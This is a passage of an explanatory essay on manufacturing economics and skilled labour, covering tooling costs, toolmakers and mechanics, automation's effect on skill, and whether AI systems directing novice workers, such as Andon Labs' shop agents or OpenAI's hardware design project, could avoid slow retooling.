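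A batch of 100 is too small to pay for even the $3,000 fixture in the example, but a shop can reuse the fixture and would recover its cost on the third batch. In the 2014 survey, about 38 percent of the shops mainly had contracts for repeating parts. Another 46 percent mainly did short runs and other work that did not repeat, so they can rarely count on a third batch.

These shops would have good reason to deskill their work if they could. According to AMT's *Job Shops by the Numbers* (2022), only 18 percent reported no shortage of skilled staff. They probably still depend on skilled staff partly because their batches are small, but many also work to tolerances of a ten-thousandth of an inch (0.0025 mm), which would be demanding at any volume.

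Computer-controlled machines lower the first threshold because the shop can switch to another part by loading a different program. If a program and a simple clamp cost $600 and save $10 a part, they pay for themselves after 60 parts, within a single batch. But somebody has to write or check each program. The Fabricator describes a skilled press operator who spends the day at a screen overseeing programs for many different parts because batches are small.

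### The product-process matrix

In 1979 Robert Hayes and Steven Wheelwright of Harvard Business School drew a grid relating what a company makes to how it makes it. One side ranks products from one-off items to standard goods sold in huge numbers. The other ranks processes from the job shop, where skilled people use general-purpose machines, through batches and assembly lines to continuous flow, as in an oil refinery. Hayes and Wheelwright expected most companies to lie near the diagonal. A job shop making a standard product would have high costs, and a company making one-off products on a line would keep paying for equipment it hardly used.

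De Meyer and Vereecke (1996), in *The Product/Process Matrix*, tested this on 1,703 French manufacturers. Companies with more standardised products used larger batches and more continuous processes, but standardisation accounted for only 23 percent of the variation between companies and 44 percent of the variation between industry averages. De Meyer and Vereecke had no reliable figures on how many units each company made, and might have found a closer fit if they had been able to include volume.

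Companies far from the diagonal were not clearly less profitable. The 62 that relied most heavily on job-shop methods for their kind of product averaged a return on investment of 12.3 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for companies near the diagonal, a difference that could be due to chance. The 115 at the other extreme, with varied products and highly continuous processes, earned 8.4 percent on their investment but had slightly higher profits on sales. De Meyer and Vereecke suggest these companies had spent heavily on flexible machines.

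American studies also disagree about how well the matrix works. *An Empirical Analysis of the Product-Process Matrix* found a strong correlation between customisation and process at 144 plants. *The diminishing utility of the product/process matrix* found that the matrix described power tool makers' strategies well until about 1980, but less well afterwards. Programmable machines would have this effect, since they make it cheaper to switch products. The matrix is therefore a fair guide to which industries use skilled labour, but the break-even formula is a better way for a company to judge whether a particular tool will pay.

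### Industries that stayed skilled

The Office of Technology Assessment listed aircraft and large turbines as typical products of piece production, in which a factory makes large parts in batches of ten or fewer. Tooling can still pay at such low volumes because each unit takes so much labour. If a $600,000 drilling fixture saves 1,000 hours on every wing, at $50 an hour, it pays for itself after 12 wings. Shipyards had a far longer run with Liberty ships, building more than 2,500 to one design.

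But an aircraft has thousands of different parts, and each may need its own tools. Willow Run had more than 30,000 dies for one bomber model. An aircraft maker can therefore afford fixtures for operations repeated many times on every wing, such as drilling rivet holes, while skilled workers bend any pipe that appears only once.

Machine-tool makers have similar difficulties, since a factory may need only one large lathe of a given type and may want it adapted to its own work. In the French study, about 74 percent of a group of 57 companies that made machine tools, gears and welding equipment were on the job-shop side of the diagonal, meaning that they used smaller batches than their products' standardisation would suggest. The figure for plastics companies was 25 percent.

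Prototypes are the extreme case of low output, since a company may build only three. It builds them to find out what to change. Production tooling would delay the first by months and might be useless for the second.

#### Lustron's steel houses

Houses seem better suited to mass production because builders put up large numbers of them, but sites differ, local building rules vary, and buyers want different layouts. After the Second World War, the American inventor Carl Strandlund tried to overcome these differences with a single product, a house made almost entirely of enamelled steel panels. His company, Lustron, set up in a former aircraft factory in Columbus, Ohio, with $37.5 million in federal loans.

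In *Lessons from Lustron*, Petrash (2008) reports that the design took more than 200,000 hours of planning and engineering. Changing the factory's settings was so expensive that Lustron could not customise the houses. Owners could not easily alter them either, or even hammer a nail into the wall.

According to CNN Money (2001), Strandlund expected to make 100 houses a day and needed 50 to break even, but never made more than 26. Time's *HOUSING*, written while the company was still operating, put the break-even point, where monthly income covers monthly costs, at 30 to 50 a day. By then Lustron had cut output to 20 a day and needed about $1 million a month to keep going, a loss of roughly $2,400 a house at 21 working days a month. A finished house cost $10,000 to $11,000, instead of the $7,000 Strandlund had predicted.

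The government began foreclosure in February 1950. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas's *Lustron Houses* gives the total as 2,680 houses, or about $14,000 of federal loans per house. That figure includes more than tooling, because the loans also covered operating losses.

A lack of buyers does not fully explain Lustron's low output. CNN Money describes high demand and long delays, while Time reports that the factory was making more houses than its dealers could handle. Both could be true if customers had ordered houses that dealers could not get built. Petrash mainly blames political pressure and opposition from the building industry. Lustron had also arranged transport for a volume it never reached. The Senate Banking and Currency Committee's *Study of Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1950) found that the company had agreed to rent 870 specially built trailers, which were nearly worthless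 for any other purpose, and tried to reduce the order within weeks.

The failure shows how quickly high fixed costs become dangerous when output stalls. A builder with a crew of carpenters can lay people off or wait for the next order, but a factory still has to pay its fixed costs. This is only one failure, though, and it had many causes, so it can't show that factory-built housing never pays.

### Wars and emergencies

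Governments in a war or an epidemic will pay for tools that might never recover their cost, so the first threshold no longer applies to them. A government that urgently needs 1,000 units won't refuse $60,000 of tooling because it saves only $15,000.

The second threshold doesn't depend on prices. If the need lasts only 30 weeks, the skilled team in the example delivers 1,200 units and the line 1,000. The government can spend more to shorten the line's 20-week lead time somewhat, for instance by paying toolmakers to work nights. If that cut the lead time to 15 weeks, the line would catch up after 25 weeks, when each had made 1,000 units. But part of the wait is for corrections that toolmakers have to make one after another, and for materials that may be scarce. Lustron received its first federal money in October 1947 and was still announcing only 25 houses a day in February 1949, partly because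 machinery and steel had been slow to arrive.

An emergency can also lower the second threshold by taking away skilled workers. If the army drafted three-quarters of the team, the rest might make 10 units a week instead of 40. The line would then catch up after about 22 weeks, when each had made only 222 units. With no skilled team, the line would be ahead from its first unit, but the buyer would still have to wait 20 weeks for that unit.

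## The skilled people who remain

A factory can run its line with novices, but the line will have to stop within weeks if nobody can sharpen the dies. The jobs that keep such a line running are its skilled residual roles. There are roughly five, though one person may do several in a small plant.

| Role | Work | Why the operator's tools can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Makes, tests and repairs dies, jigs, fixtures and gauges | A jig guides the person who uses it, but not the person who makes it |
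| Machine setter | Installs the tools, adjusts the machine and checks the first part | A badly installed fixture puts every part in the wrong place |
| Maintenance technician | Finds out why a machine has stopped or drifted, and repairs it | One symptom can have several causes |
| Inspector | Looks for faults that gauges miss and decides what to do with doubtful parts | Each gauge checks only one feature |
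| Process engineer | Chooses the operations and their limits, and changes them when a fault keeps returning | The cause may be at another station |

Toolmakers still file and grind parts until they fit together, the work that interchangeable parts removed from Ford's assembly line. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, toolmakers sometimes have to work to within 0.0001 inch (0.0025 mm).

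### A worn die

Suppose a press punches a hole in 5,000 steel brackets a day. A punch pushes the metal through an opening in the die that is only slightly wider than the punch. As the edges of the punch and die wear, they leave a burr, a sharp raised lip around the hole. The drawing allows a burr of 0.1 mm. (The figures in this example are invented but plausible.)

The operator notices nothing, because the go/no-go gauge still fits the hole. An inspector who samples the brackets every hour measures a burr of 0.15 mm. The previous sample was fine, so up to 625 brackets made since then may be faulty. The inspector sets them aside and works out whether the burr matters. It might be harmless under a washer but could cut through a cable.

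A burr can have causes other than a worn die. If it is on only one side of the hole, the punch has probably shifted, and sharpening it wouldn't help. The setter therefore checks the alignment and the thickness of the steel, and a maintenance technician checks the press for looseness, which would soon ruin a new edge. In this case they find nothing wrong, and the burr goes all the way round, so they send the die to the toolmaker.

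The toolmaker grinds a thin layer off the punch and die to restore their edges, then puts spacers underneath to make up the lost height. The setter reinstalls them and presses a few brackets, and the operator starts again once the inspector approves the brackets. If the die lasted only 20,000 strokes instead of the expected 50,000, the process engineer also has to find out why, for example whether the supplier has started sending harder steel.

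The factory can deskill some of this work too. A counter could stop the press after 45,000 strokes, and the operator could swap in a sharpened spare punch held in a quick-change mount. But somebody has to choose the stroke limit, sharpen the spares and design the mount. The counter also won't help if the punch chips after 3,000 strokes.

### How many the line needs

At 5,000 brackets a day, the die needs sharpening every ten working days. If this takes four hours, one toolmaker working 40 hours a week can keep the dies on 20 presses sharp. If ten novices work at each press and the stations it supplies, the factory needs one toolmaker for every 200 novices.

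If that toolmaker leaves, a press with a newly sharpened die and no spare can run for ten working days. With five sharpened spares, it can run for sixty. The factory needs very few toolmakers, but it cannot run indefinitely without one. If it sent its dies to an outside shop instead, it would employ no toolmakers but would depend on them just as much.

Many toolmakers work in small shops. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tooling company, wrote that the American tool and die industry had about 85,000 production workers. He said that 90 percent of its companies had fewer than fifty employees and more than half had fewer than ten.

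Figures for Ford are incomplete. Highland Park's roughly 220 roving inspectors were less than 2 percent of a workforce of about 13,000. Ford's estimates of training time don't show how many skilled people remained, because they count kinds of job rather than people. At Lockland, the roughly 600 supervisors and other key workers planned would have been about 6 percent of the workforce.

Counting the toolmakers in a running factory also leaves out the people who prepared it for production. At Willow Run, 900 people worked just on designing the tooling. A manufacturer may therefore need far more of these skilled people before production begins than afterwards.

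Current American figures come from the same Bureau of Labor Statistics page and from the bureau's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*. The training time for toolmakers comes from a 2013 copy of *How to Become a Machinist or Tool and Die Maker*.

| | Tool and die makers | Industrial machinery mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 56,700 (2025) | 439,600 (2024) |
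| Expected change over ten years | −9% | +16% |
| Median annual pay | $64,050 (2025) | $63,760 (2024) |
| Time to train | 4 to 5 years | More than a year on the job |

American manufacturing employs a little under 13 million people, so fewer than one in 200 is a toolmaker. About half of all mechanics and related maintenance workers are in manufacturing. If the share is the same for mechanics alone, they make up between 1.5 and 2 percent of the manufacturing workforce.

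Mechanics often need years of training and experience before they can diagnose every problem they find, according to the Department of Energy's *Career Map*. If a machine vibrates, for example, the cause may be a worn belt, a weak motor bearing or something else. An employer who can train operators in a week therefore can't replace the mechanics nearly as fast.

### When toolmakers were scarce

A strike in 1939 showed how much General Motors depended on its toolmakers. The company was preparing its 1940 models that July when Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers called about 7,000 tool and die makers and other skilled workers out on strike. General Motors had well over 100,000 other hourly workers, but they could not build the new cars without the new tools. The company could have kept making the old models for a time, so the strike threatened the changeover more than daily production.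 General Motors recognised Reuther's side of the divided union after about four weeks.

In December 1940 Reuther proposed making aircraft in car factories. He wanted the car companies to postpone their next models by six months, which he estimated would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make tools for aircraft. The companies replied that few of their machines were suitable for aircraft work, and they kept making cars until the government stopped them in February 1942. So some of the shortage of toolmakers came from how the country used the ones it had. But Reuther's figures were part of a union's campaign, and we can't tell from his plan how many aircraft the country lost by rejecting it.

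In Coventry, a centre of British aircraft and engine production, deskilling made it harder to keep toolmakers. Production workers were paid by the piece, and good tooling helped them work fast, so some earned more than the toolmakers who made their tools. A toolmaker could get a raise by leaving the toolroom for a simpler job. In January 1941, employers and the engineering union agreed that toolmakers would earn at least the average for skilled production workers in the district.

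It is hard to tell how much these shortages reduced wartime output, because factories were also waiting for machine tools, materials and final designs. A plant that lacked all of these would have been late even with enough toolmakers.

Employers could divide some toolroom work, as they had divided lens grinding, and give the simpler cuts to less experienced machinists. That would have stretched the supply of toolmakers, but someone still had to plan each tool, fit it together and correct it after try-out.

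### Whether automation removes skill or moves it

James Bright of Harvard Business School studied thirteen highly automated operations for *Automation and Management* (1958). He ranked equipment on 17 levels, from bare hands to machines that anticipate a problem and adjust themselves. In his judgment, operators need more skill as their tools become more powerful, but less once the machine controls itself. Bright had expected automation to raise skill requirements and was surprised by how seldom it did. Some plants even needed less skill from their whole workforce, including maintenance.

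Pay systems reflected this change. Unterberger's *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques* quotes Bright's observation that a careful evaluation often rated the automated job as worth less than the one it replaced. But these ratings covered one job at a time. If a lamp now signals that a machine has jammed, the operator's job may need less judgment, but a setter or mechanic still has to find the cause.

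Automation can also reduce several jobs until each has too little work to occupy one person. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, wrote that this happened more often than the complete elimination of a job, and that employers could combine the remaining work into a new job. The new job might need more skill than the old ones if it included repairs, or less if it consisted of loading several machines.

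In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman accepted that employers created technical jobs when they moved work away from direct production. He thought these jobs were few and mostly close to management, and that routine technical and clerical jobs outnumbered them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automated machinery to create more work for industrial mechanics, and it projects 70,700 more of these jobs over ten years. It expects 1,600 fewer jobs for machinery maintenance workers, who do simpler repairs, partly because mechanics will take over their tasks. Automation is also one reason it expects 5,200 fewer toolmakers, although that projection covers a slightly later decade. These forecasts suggest that automation can increase demand for one skilled role while reducing it for another. They don't show whether the average mechanic will need more skill.

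#### Machinist or programmer

*Social Choice in Machine Design*, by the historian David Noble, describes a case in which engineers could choose whose skill an automated machine tool would rely on. A machinist who cuts a complicated metal shape has to plan each pass of the tool and adjust it during the cut. According to Noble, General Electric developed a system called record-playback in 1946–47, which recorded a machinist's movements during the first cut so that the machine could repeat them. With the rival system, numerical control, a programmer converted a mathematical description of the shape into commands for the machine.

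Record-playback still needed a machinist to make a good first part, but numerical control let a company move the planning to an office. Noble argued that managers and the military favoured numerical control partly because they expected it to give them more control over the shop floor. The developers of numerical control at MIT and in the US Air Force thought programming would be easy because they overlooked the machinists' tacit knowledge. The early machines worked poorly, and the military spent $62 million on development alone.

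A programmer needs much of the knowledge the machinist had used. Ham wrote that a programmer had to understand cutting speed, cutting force, tool life, vibration and the shape of the cutting edge, among other things. Taylor's slide rules had covered several of these variables.

Numerical control also had a technical advantage over record-playback, which could only repeat what a machinist had already done. Some aircraft parts had curves that even an excellent machinist would struggle to cut by hand. So the Air Force had a reason to prefer numerical control even if it didn't care who controlled the shop floor.

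In his letter objecting to Noble, Kuttner wrote that he had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and that this machinist now planned the cut as well as carrying it out. He conceded that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but said they owned fewer than 10 percent of the machines and small job shops about 90 percent. James Fallows, the journalist whose review of Noble's book had prompted the letter, replied that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of numerically controlled equipment.

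Fallows's figures make it unlikely that small shops were as typical as Kuttner claimed. But both men's accounts suggest that companies using the same technology could divide the work differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes both arrangements. Some companies have separate programmers, while many tool and die makers can both write the program and run the machine.

#### The hardest cases

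Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined operators whose job is only to watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Her main examples came from process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator loses the easy work and may have to handle a rare, confusing fault with little recent practice.

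When experienced process operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators tend to overshoot one way and then the other. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only been monitoring may become inexperienced again, because physical skills fade without use. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Some operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm may not have that long.

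Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. She also thought that written procedures were inadequate for unfamiliar faults, and that it made little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

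Her argument applies less to a bracket press. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A novice can stop a press and call a mechanic, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and its crew may have only minutes to find the problem. A factory can therefore use less skilled operators if its process is safe to stop, though it loses output while they wait for help.

The mechanic who answers the call also needs practice. If each line has two serious faults a year, a mechanic who looks after one line sees two, while a mechanic who looks after twenty sees about forty. Sharing mechanics between lines therefore keeps them in practice and reduces the number a factory needs, but when several lines fail at once, some have to wait.

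Bainbridge's concern about the next generation is harder to address. She noted that the first people to monitor automated plants had often run them by hand, but their successors would not have done so. People can still learn these skills in factories, where trainee machinists and toolmakers often start as machine operators and gradually take on harder work. But an operator who only loads brackets will learn little about why a die wears. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator, though she pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training.

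## Could an AI working through human hands skip the redesign?

An AI system might make up for some of the skill a factory lacks by giving every novice an expert adviser. In AI-directed human labour, people do physical work while an AI system plans and guides their actions. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make the strongest published case for it in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought. They think it could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work, though they call the note rough and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

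In Davidson and Hadshar's account, workers carry phones or other sensors, and an AI system uses the pictures and sound to advise each of them in real time. It also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories operate, and adjusts the plans for large projects as people carry them out. Some of those improvements would involve redesigning the work, so they don't claim that an AI could skip redesign. But they think this stage requires only better AI, not better robots, and could therefore come fairly quickly if regulation and workers allow it.

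### Where the tenfold figure comes from

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | Differences between workers in the same firm |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Differences between firms |
| More manual workers | about 2 | An assumption that many office workers change jobs |
| Together | about 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

For the first factor, Davidson and Hadshar use a study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average output. Three standard deviations would give 1.6 times, and a similar study gives 1.9. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is three standard deviations above average, so the forecast assumes that guidance could make a typical worker as productive as the best in 740. The studies compared people who already did the job, so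 they don't measure how much guidance would help somebody who had never done it.

For firms, Davidson and Hadshar go up two standard deviations in productivity, which gives a factor between 1.7 and 3.7. They explain in a footnote that they stopped at two because productivity also depends on things like the quality of a firm's equipment, which AI would improve much more slowly without advanced robots. Stopping at two lowers the figure but doesn't remove the effect of equipment, because a firm can be that far above average largely by having better machines. The wartime management courses raised productivity by 27 percent after ten years. Constant guidance might do far more than a short course, but a threefold gain is still much larger than 27 percent.

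The assumption that the workforce doubles has no source, and it depends more on novices than any other part of the estimate, since few office workers have run a press. If the newcomers were half as productive as existing workers, the workforce would grow by the equivalent of 50 percent. They would also have to share the same equipment. Economists commonly assume that output then rises with labour to the power of two-thirds, so the factor would be 1.5^(2/3), or about 1.3, and the total would be about 8 instead of 12. A night shift would help by using machines that now stand idle.

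### What would have to be true

Most of the tenfold gain would come from people who already do physical work and from better management. It is a different claim that an AI could open skilled jobs to novices without a long wait for new tools. That claim needs six things to be true:

1. An AI can guide many workers at once.
2. Live guidance can replace most manual skill.
3. Redesign can remove the need for the skill that guidance can't replace.
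4. An AI can do the design work quickly.
5. Making the tools and trying them out will not hold the project up.
6. The skilled people whom the work still needs will cooperate, or the AI can manage without them.

The speed of design and toolmaking matters only because live guidance probably can't replace all manual skill. If it could, nobody would need new tools and an AI could skip the redesign.

### Guiding many workers at once

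A developer can run millions of copies of a trained model, so a shortage of advisers is unlikely to be the obstacle. Warehouse software already directs people through whole shifts, but it works from scanned records of where everything is. AI agents, programs that carry out longer tasks on their own, have recently tried to manage people with much less preparation.

The best-documented attempt is a shop in San Francisco. The start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. But SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and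 had to find someone at the last minute. Andon Labs also helped with the permits and formally employed the staff.

After four months the shop had three employees and was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

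In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told Luna to look it up. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

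Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the baristas. According to Fortune (2026), Mona hired baristas by posting the job, screening applications, interviewing people by phone and making the offers. Mona was worse at managing supplies. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and repeatedly missed the bakery's deadline for bread, so the staff bought pastries at a supermarket. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, says that Mona spent about $38,000 in the first months and took in $9,000. Mona began to cut its orders after Andon Labs moved it to a different AI model, so some of these failures may be specific to particular models.

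Luna and Mona failed to keep track of one small workplace, and adding more copies would not fix that. Their employees could often correct mistakes because they knew more about the workplace than the agent did. A novice with no experience of the work would be less able to do this.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single tasks. Two weeks after launch, it claimed 539,000 registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings visible on 20 February. People had applied almost 51,000 times, but only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker slot filled. Almost 92 percent of the tasks could be done remotely, so few needed a worker in a particular place.

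Some agents did get physical work done. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. It also lists jobs such as counting pigeons and playing badminton. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Humans also write some of the requests, and heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that the more absurd ones may exist mainly for publicity. The company's profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, mentions an AI-managed laundromat but gives no results.

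These cases show fairly clearly that an AI agent can find and pay people. They provide almost no evidence about whether it can make a novice skilled, because nobody in them tried to do that. The shop assistants unlocked the door and stocked shelves, and the baristas made the coffee while Mona did the ordering.

### What guidance leaves to the hands

The direct evidence on live guidance is mixed. In the biology trial, language models gave novices no clear advantage over the internet alone. Projected or virtual instructions reduced errors in several assembly experiments, but most of these used toy bricks or prepared parts.

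Another reasonable objection is that nobody can micromanage a person into being good with their hands. People need to build muscle memory, and an AI that kept improving the process would keep making their practice obsolete. This objection is strong for a job like overhead welding, but weaker for a job that somebody has already made small. For example, the second shift at the car factory did well after a week of watching, on a line that others had already improved. This reply to the objection depends on redesign, so it can't be a reason to skip redesign.

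The economist David Autor thinks AI will mainly extend expertise people already have. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house by following a YouTube video. He has never handled electrical pliers, and partway through he finds that his fuse box differs from the one in the video. An electrician would know what to do next, but Autor risks a shock or a fire. He adds that an experienced medical worker might learn to use a new type of catheter with guidance from an AI. An untrained adult might also succeed, but only if nothing unexpected happened.

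The studies Autor cites are about office work. In one, novice customer service agents using software that suggested replies reached the level of experienced colleagues in three months instead of ten. But an agent can send a suggested reply unchanged, whereas a welder given a suggestion still has to make the weld. In another study, help from an AI didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses, even though its predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of them. The radiologists often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Novices are unlikely to be better than trained doctors at judging when to trust such advice.

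The fuse box is not quite a fair test of live guidance, though, because a video can't respond to what is in front of the viewer. An AI with a camera might detect that his fuse box was different and tell him to stop, although he would still have to make the connections himself.

Autor also keeps the job the same in both examples. Elsewhere in the essay he describes how mass production broke the artisan's work into simple steps, but he doesn't ask what AI could do with that method. A manufacturer can redesign a test or a bracket in advance so that a novice needs little skill, but it can't do much about wiring installed in a wall a century ago. His argument therefore seems right for repairs, emergencies and other work that differs every time, but much less convincing for making the same part ten thousand times.

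Even for repeated work, redesign has rarely removed all the skill, partly because designers can't foresee every error. An AI might foresee more, particularly if it had recordings of many novices doing the job.

### Letting the AI do the designing

The best case so far of AI planning a manufactured product comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. In November 2026 its *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* described a small voice-controlled device for giving instructions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Two employees ran the work as a side project to see whether the model GPT-6 Astra could design the device without a person editing the design.

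According to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware*, GPT-6 Astra designed the hardware device's case, chose the electronic components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the software in less than a week. A contract manufacturer then produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. The design needed several rounds of review before anyone could make it, because the model did not consistently account for manufacturing constraints, tolerances and assembly details.

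Those things separate what Buckingham called a manufacturing design from an inventor's design. A designer also has to get them right to make a product easy for novices to make. The project did not test that, since an existing manufacturer did the work with its own equipment and staff, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has reported a die or fixture from the same process.

The models are improving quickly at the parts of the job that a computer can score. On BenchCAD 2.0, which includes reconstructing three-dimensional parts, an unreleased OpenAI model averaged 0.875, compared with 0.594 for Astra at its highest setting. Diario TI notes that the available reports don't say who developed the test or whether anybody checked the results independently. OpenAI also reported that its hardware teams' use of its models rose 23-fold between February and October, but that measures how much text the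 models processed, not how much time the engineers saved.

AI will probably soon take only days to do most of the drawing and programming for ordinary tools. It is harder to tell whether AI can also predict how a particular batch of steel will spring back in a particular press. The number of try-out rounds would be a better measure of that than any benchmark.

### The weeks that remain

The 38-week calendar for a set of dies for a car-body part can show how much time would be left if an AI designed the dies instantly. All the durations in the calendar except the total and the try-out are assumptions. The estimate also assumes that the customer changes nothing and that the toolmaker can start at once. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

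| Change | Weeks until the customer approves the dies |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Planning, design and programming take no time | 34 |
| The steel and castings are already in stock | 30 |
| Try-out takes 2 weeks instead of 12 | 20 |
| Machining takes 6 weeks instead of 12 | 14 |

Instant design accounts for only four of the 24 weeks saved. The shorter try-out accounts for another ten, assuming the dies need only one round of correction. One team has managed that on one car panel, but no one has shown that an AI can do it regularly. The other ten weeks saved come from spare steel and extra machines, which a rich customer could buy without any AI.

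Even if every other step took no time, try-out would still take the published nine to fourteen weeks, a rough minimum unless the AI reduced the number of rounds. Suppose the dies take 14 to 34 weeks, the finished line makes 100 units a week, and a skilled team makes 40. If the team started work on the same day as the dies were begun, the line's total output would overtake the team's after 23 to 57 weeks.

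The wait depends on what the novices have to make, and dies are close to the worst case. Volkswagen's plant in Portugal printed simple plastic jigs in four to ten days. If an AI could design such a jig in minutes, there would be little left to wait for except the printing and a trial with its users. Novices could be drilling wooden panels within a week or two, long before anyone could give them dies for a car door.

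New factories take longer to build than new tools. Davidson and Hadshar put construction time at one to two years, or under a year for very ambitious projects. They calculate that better workers and better management would together make production six times as fast. But when they estimate how quickly robot factories could multiply, they use a factor of only two to four, because a sixfold gain seemed too much "given the difficulty of quickly making new factories". The same caution ought to apply to AI-directed people wherever the extra output needs new buildings and machines.

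### Whether the skilled people would cooperate

An AI could shorten the wait if it had enough toolmakers, but it would struggle to find them. Willow Run had more than 30,000 dies. If each took 500 hours of a toolmaker's time, which is only a guess, a similar factory today would need 15 million hours, or 7,500 toolmakers for a year. That is about 13 percent of toolmakers in the United States. AI could do the work of most of the 900 people who designed Willow Run's tooling, but people who can file and fit tooling would be as scarce as before.

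Robots can't yet supply the missing labour. The robot maker 1X finished a factory in California within a few months, with capacity for 10,000 humanoid robots in its first year. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026) reports that the factory doesn't use its robots to build more robots, although the founder wants it to eventually. He said the company needed a lot of skilled labour to expand as it wanted.

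Most skilled people will probably work for anyone who pays them. Luna, an AI, hired a muralist through Yelp, according to an NBC News report carried by Claw Times. The muralist felt misled on learning that the client was an AI, but finished the job. One mural is weak evidence, and an AI that depended on a few toolmakers would be as exposed to a strike as General Motors was in 1939. If the toolmakers came to think the AI was working against them, training replacements would take four or five years, or perhaps somewhat less with good guidance.

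#### Using what already exists

The muralist and OpenAI's contract manufacturer also suggest a way around the problem. An AI with money may be able to hire skilled workers instead of turning novices into them, and use a supplier that already has the tools it needs. For a few hundred units, this does skip the redesign and is clearly the better plan. General Motors was able to deliver ventilators so quickly in 2020 for much the same reason.

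The plan gets harder as the order grows. A die shop hired by one customer has less time for others, so the total supply of dies hardly changes, and reassigning the same toolmakers could not raise output tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to making whatever is most valuable, in this case robots, which would help for a while. But American car companies also had factories and toolmakers in 1941, and Willow Run still took well over a year to complete its first bomber.

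An AI might also prefer existing machines to novices. It could reprogram old equipment and train the control software in a simulation instead of teaching people. At present, people adapt to new designs much faster than machines do. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, told CNBC that when a design changes, "you can retrain a human in a day", whereas changing the automation takes three to six months. The News International's *Ex-OpenAI executive Bob McGrew launches Arda to accelerate US manufacturing* repeats the remark. McGrew sells software meant to shorten those months, so he has a reason to overstate them, and he presumably meant workers who already know the factory. If software cut the change to a few days, a factory with programmable machines would have much less reason to employ AI-directed novices.
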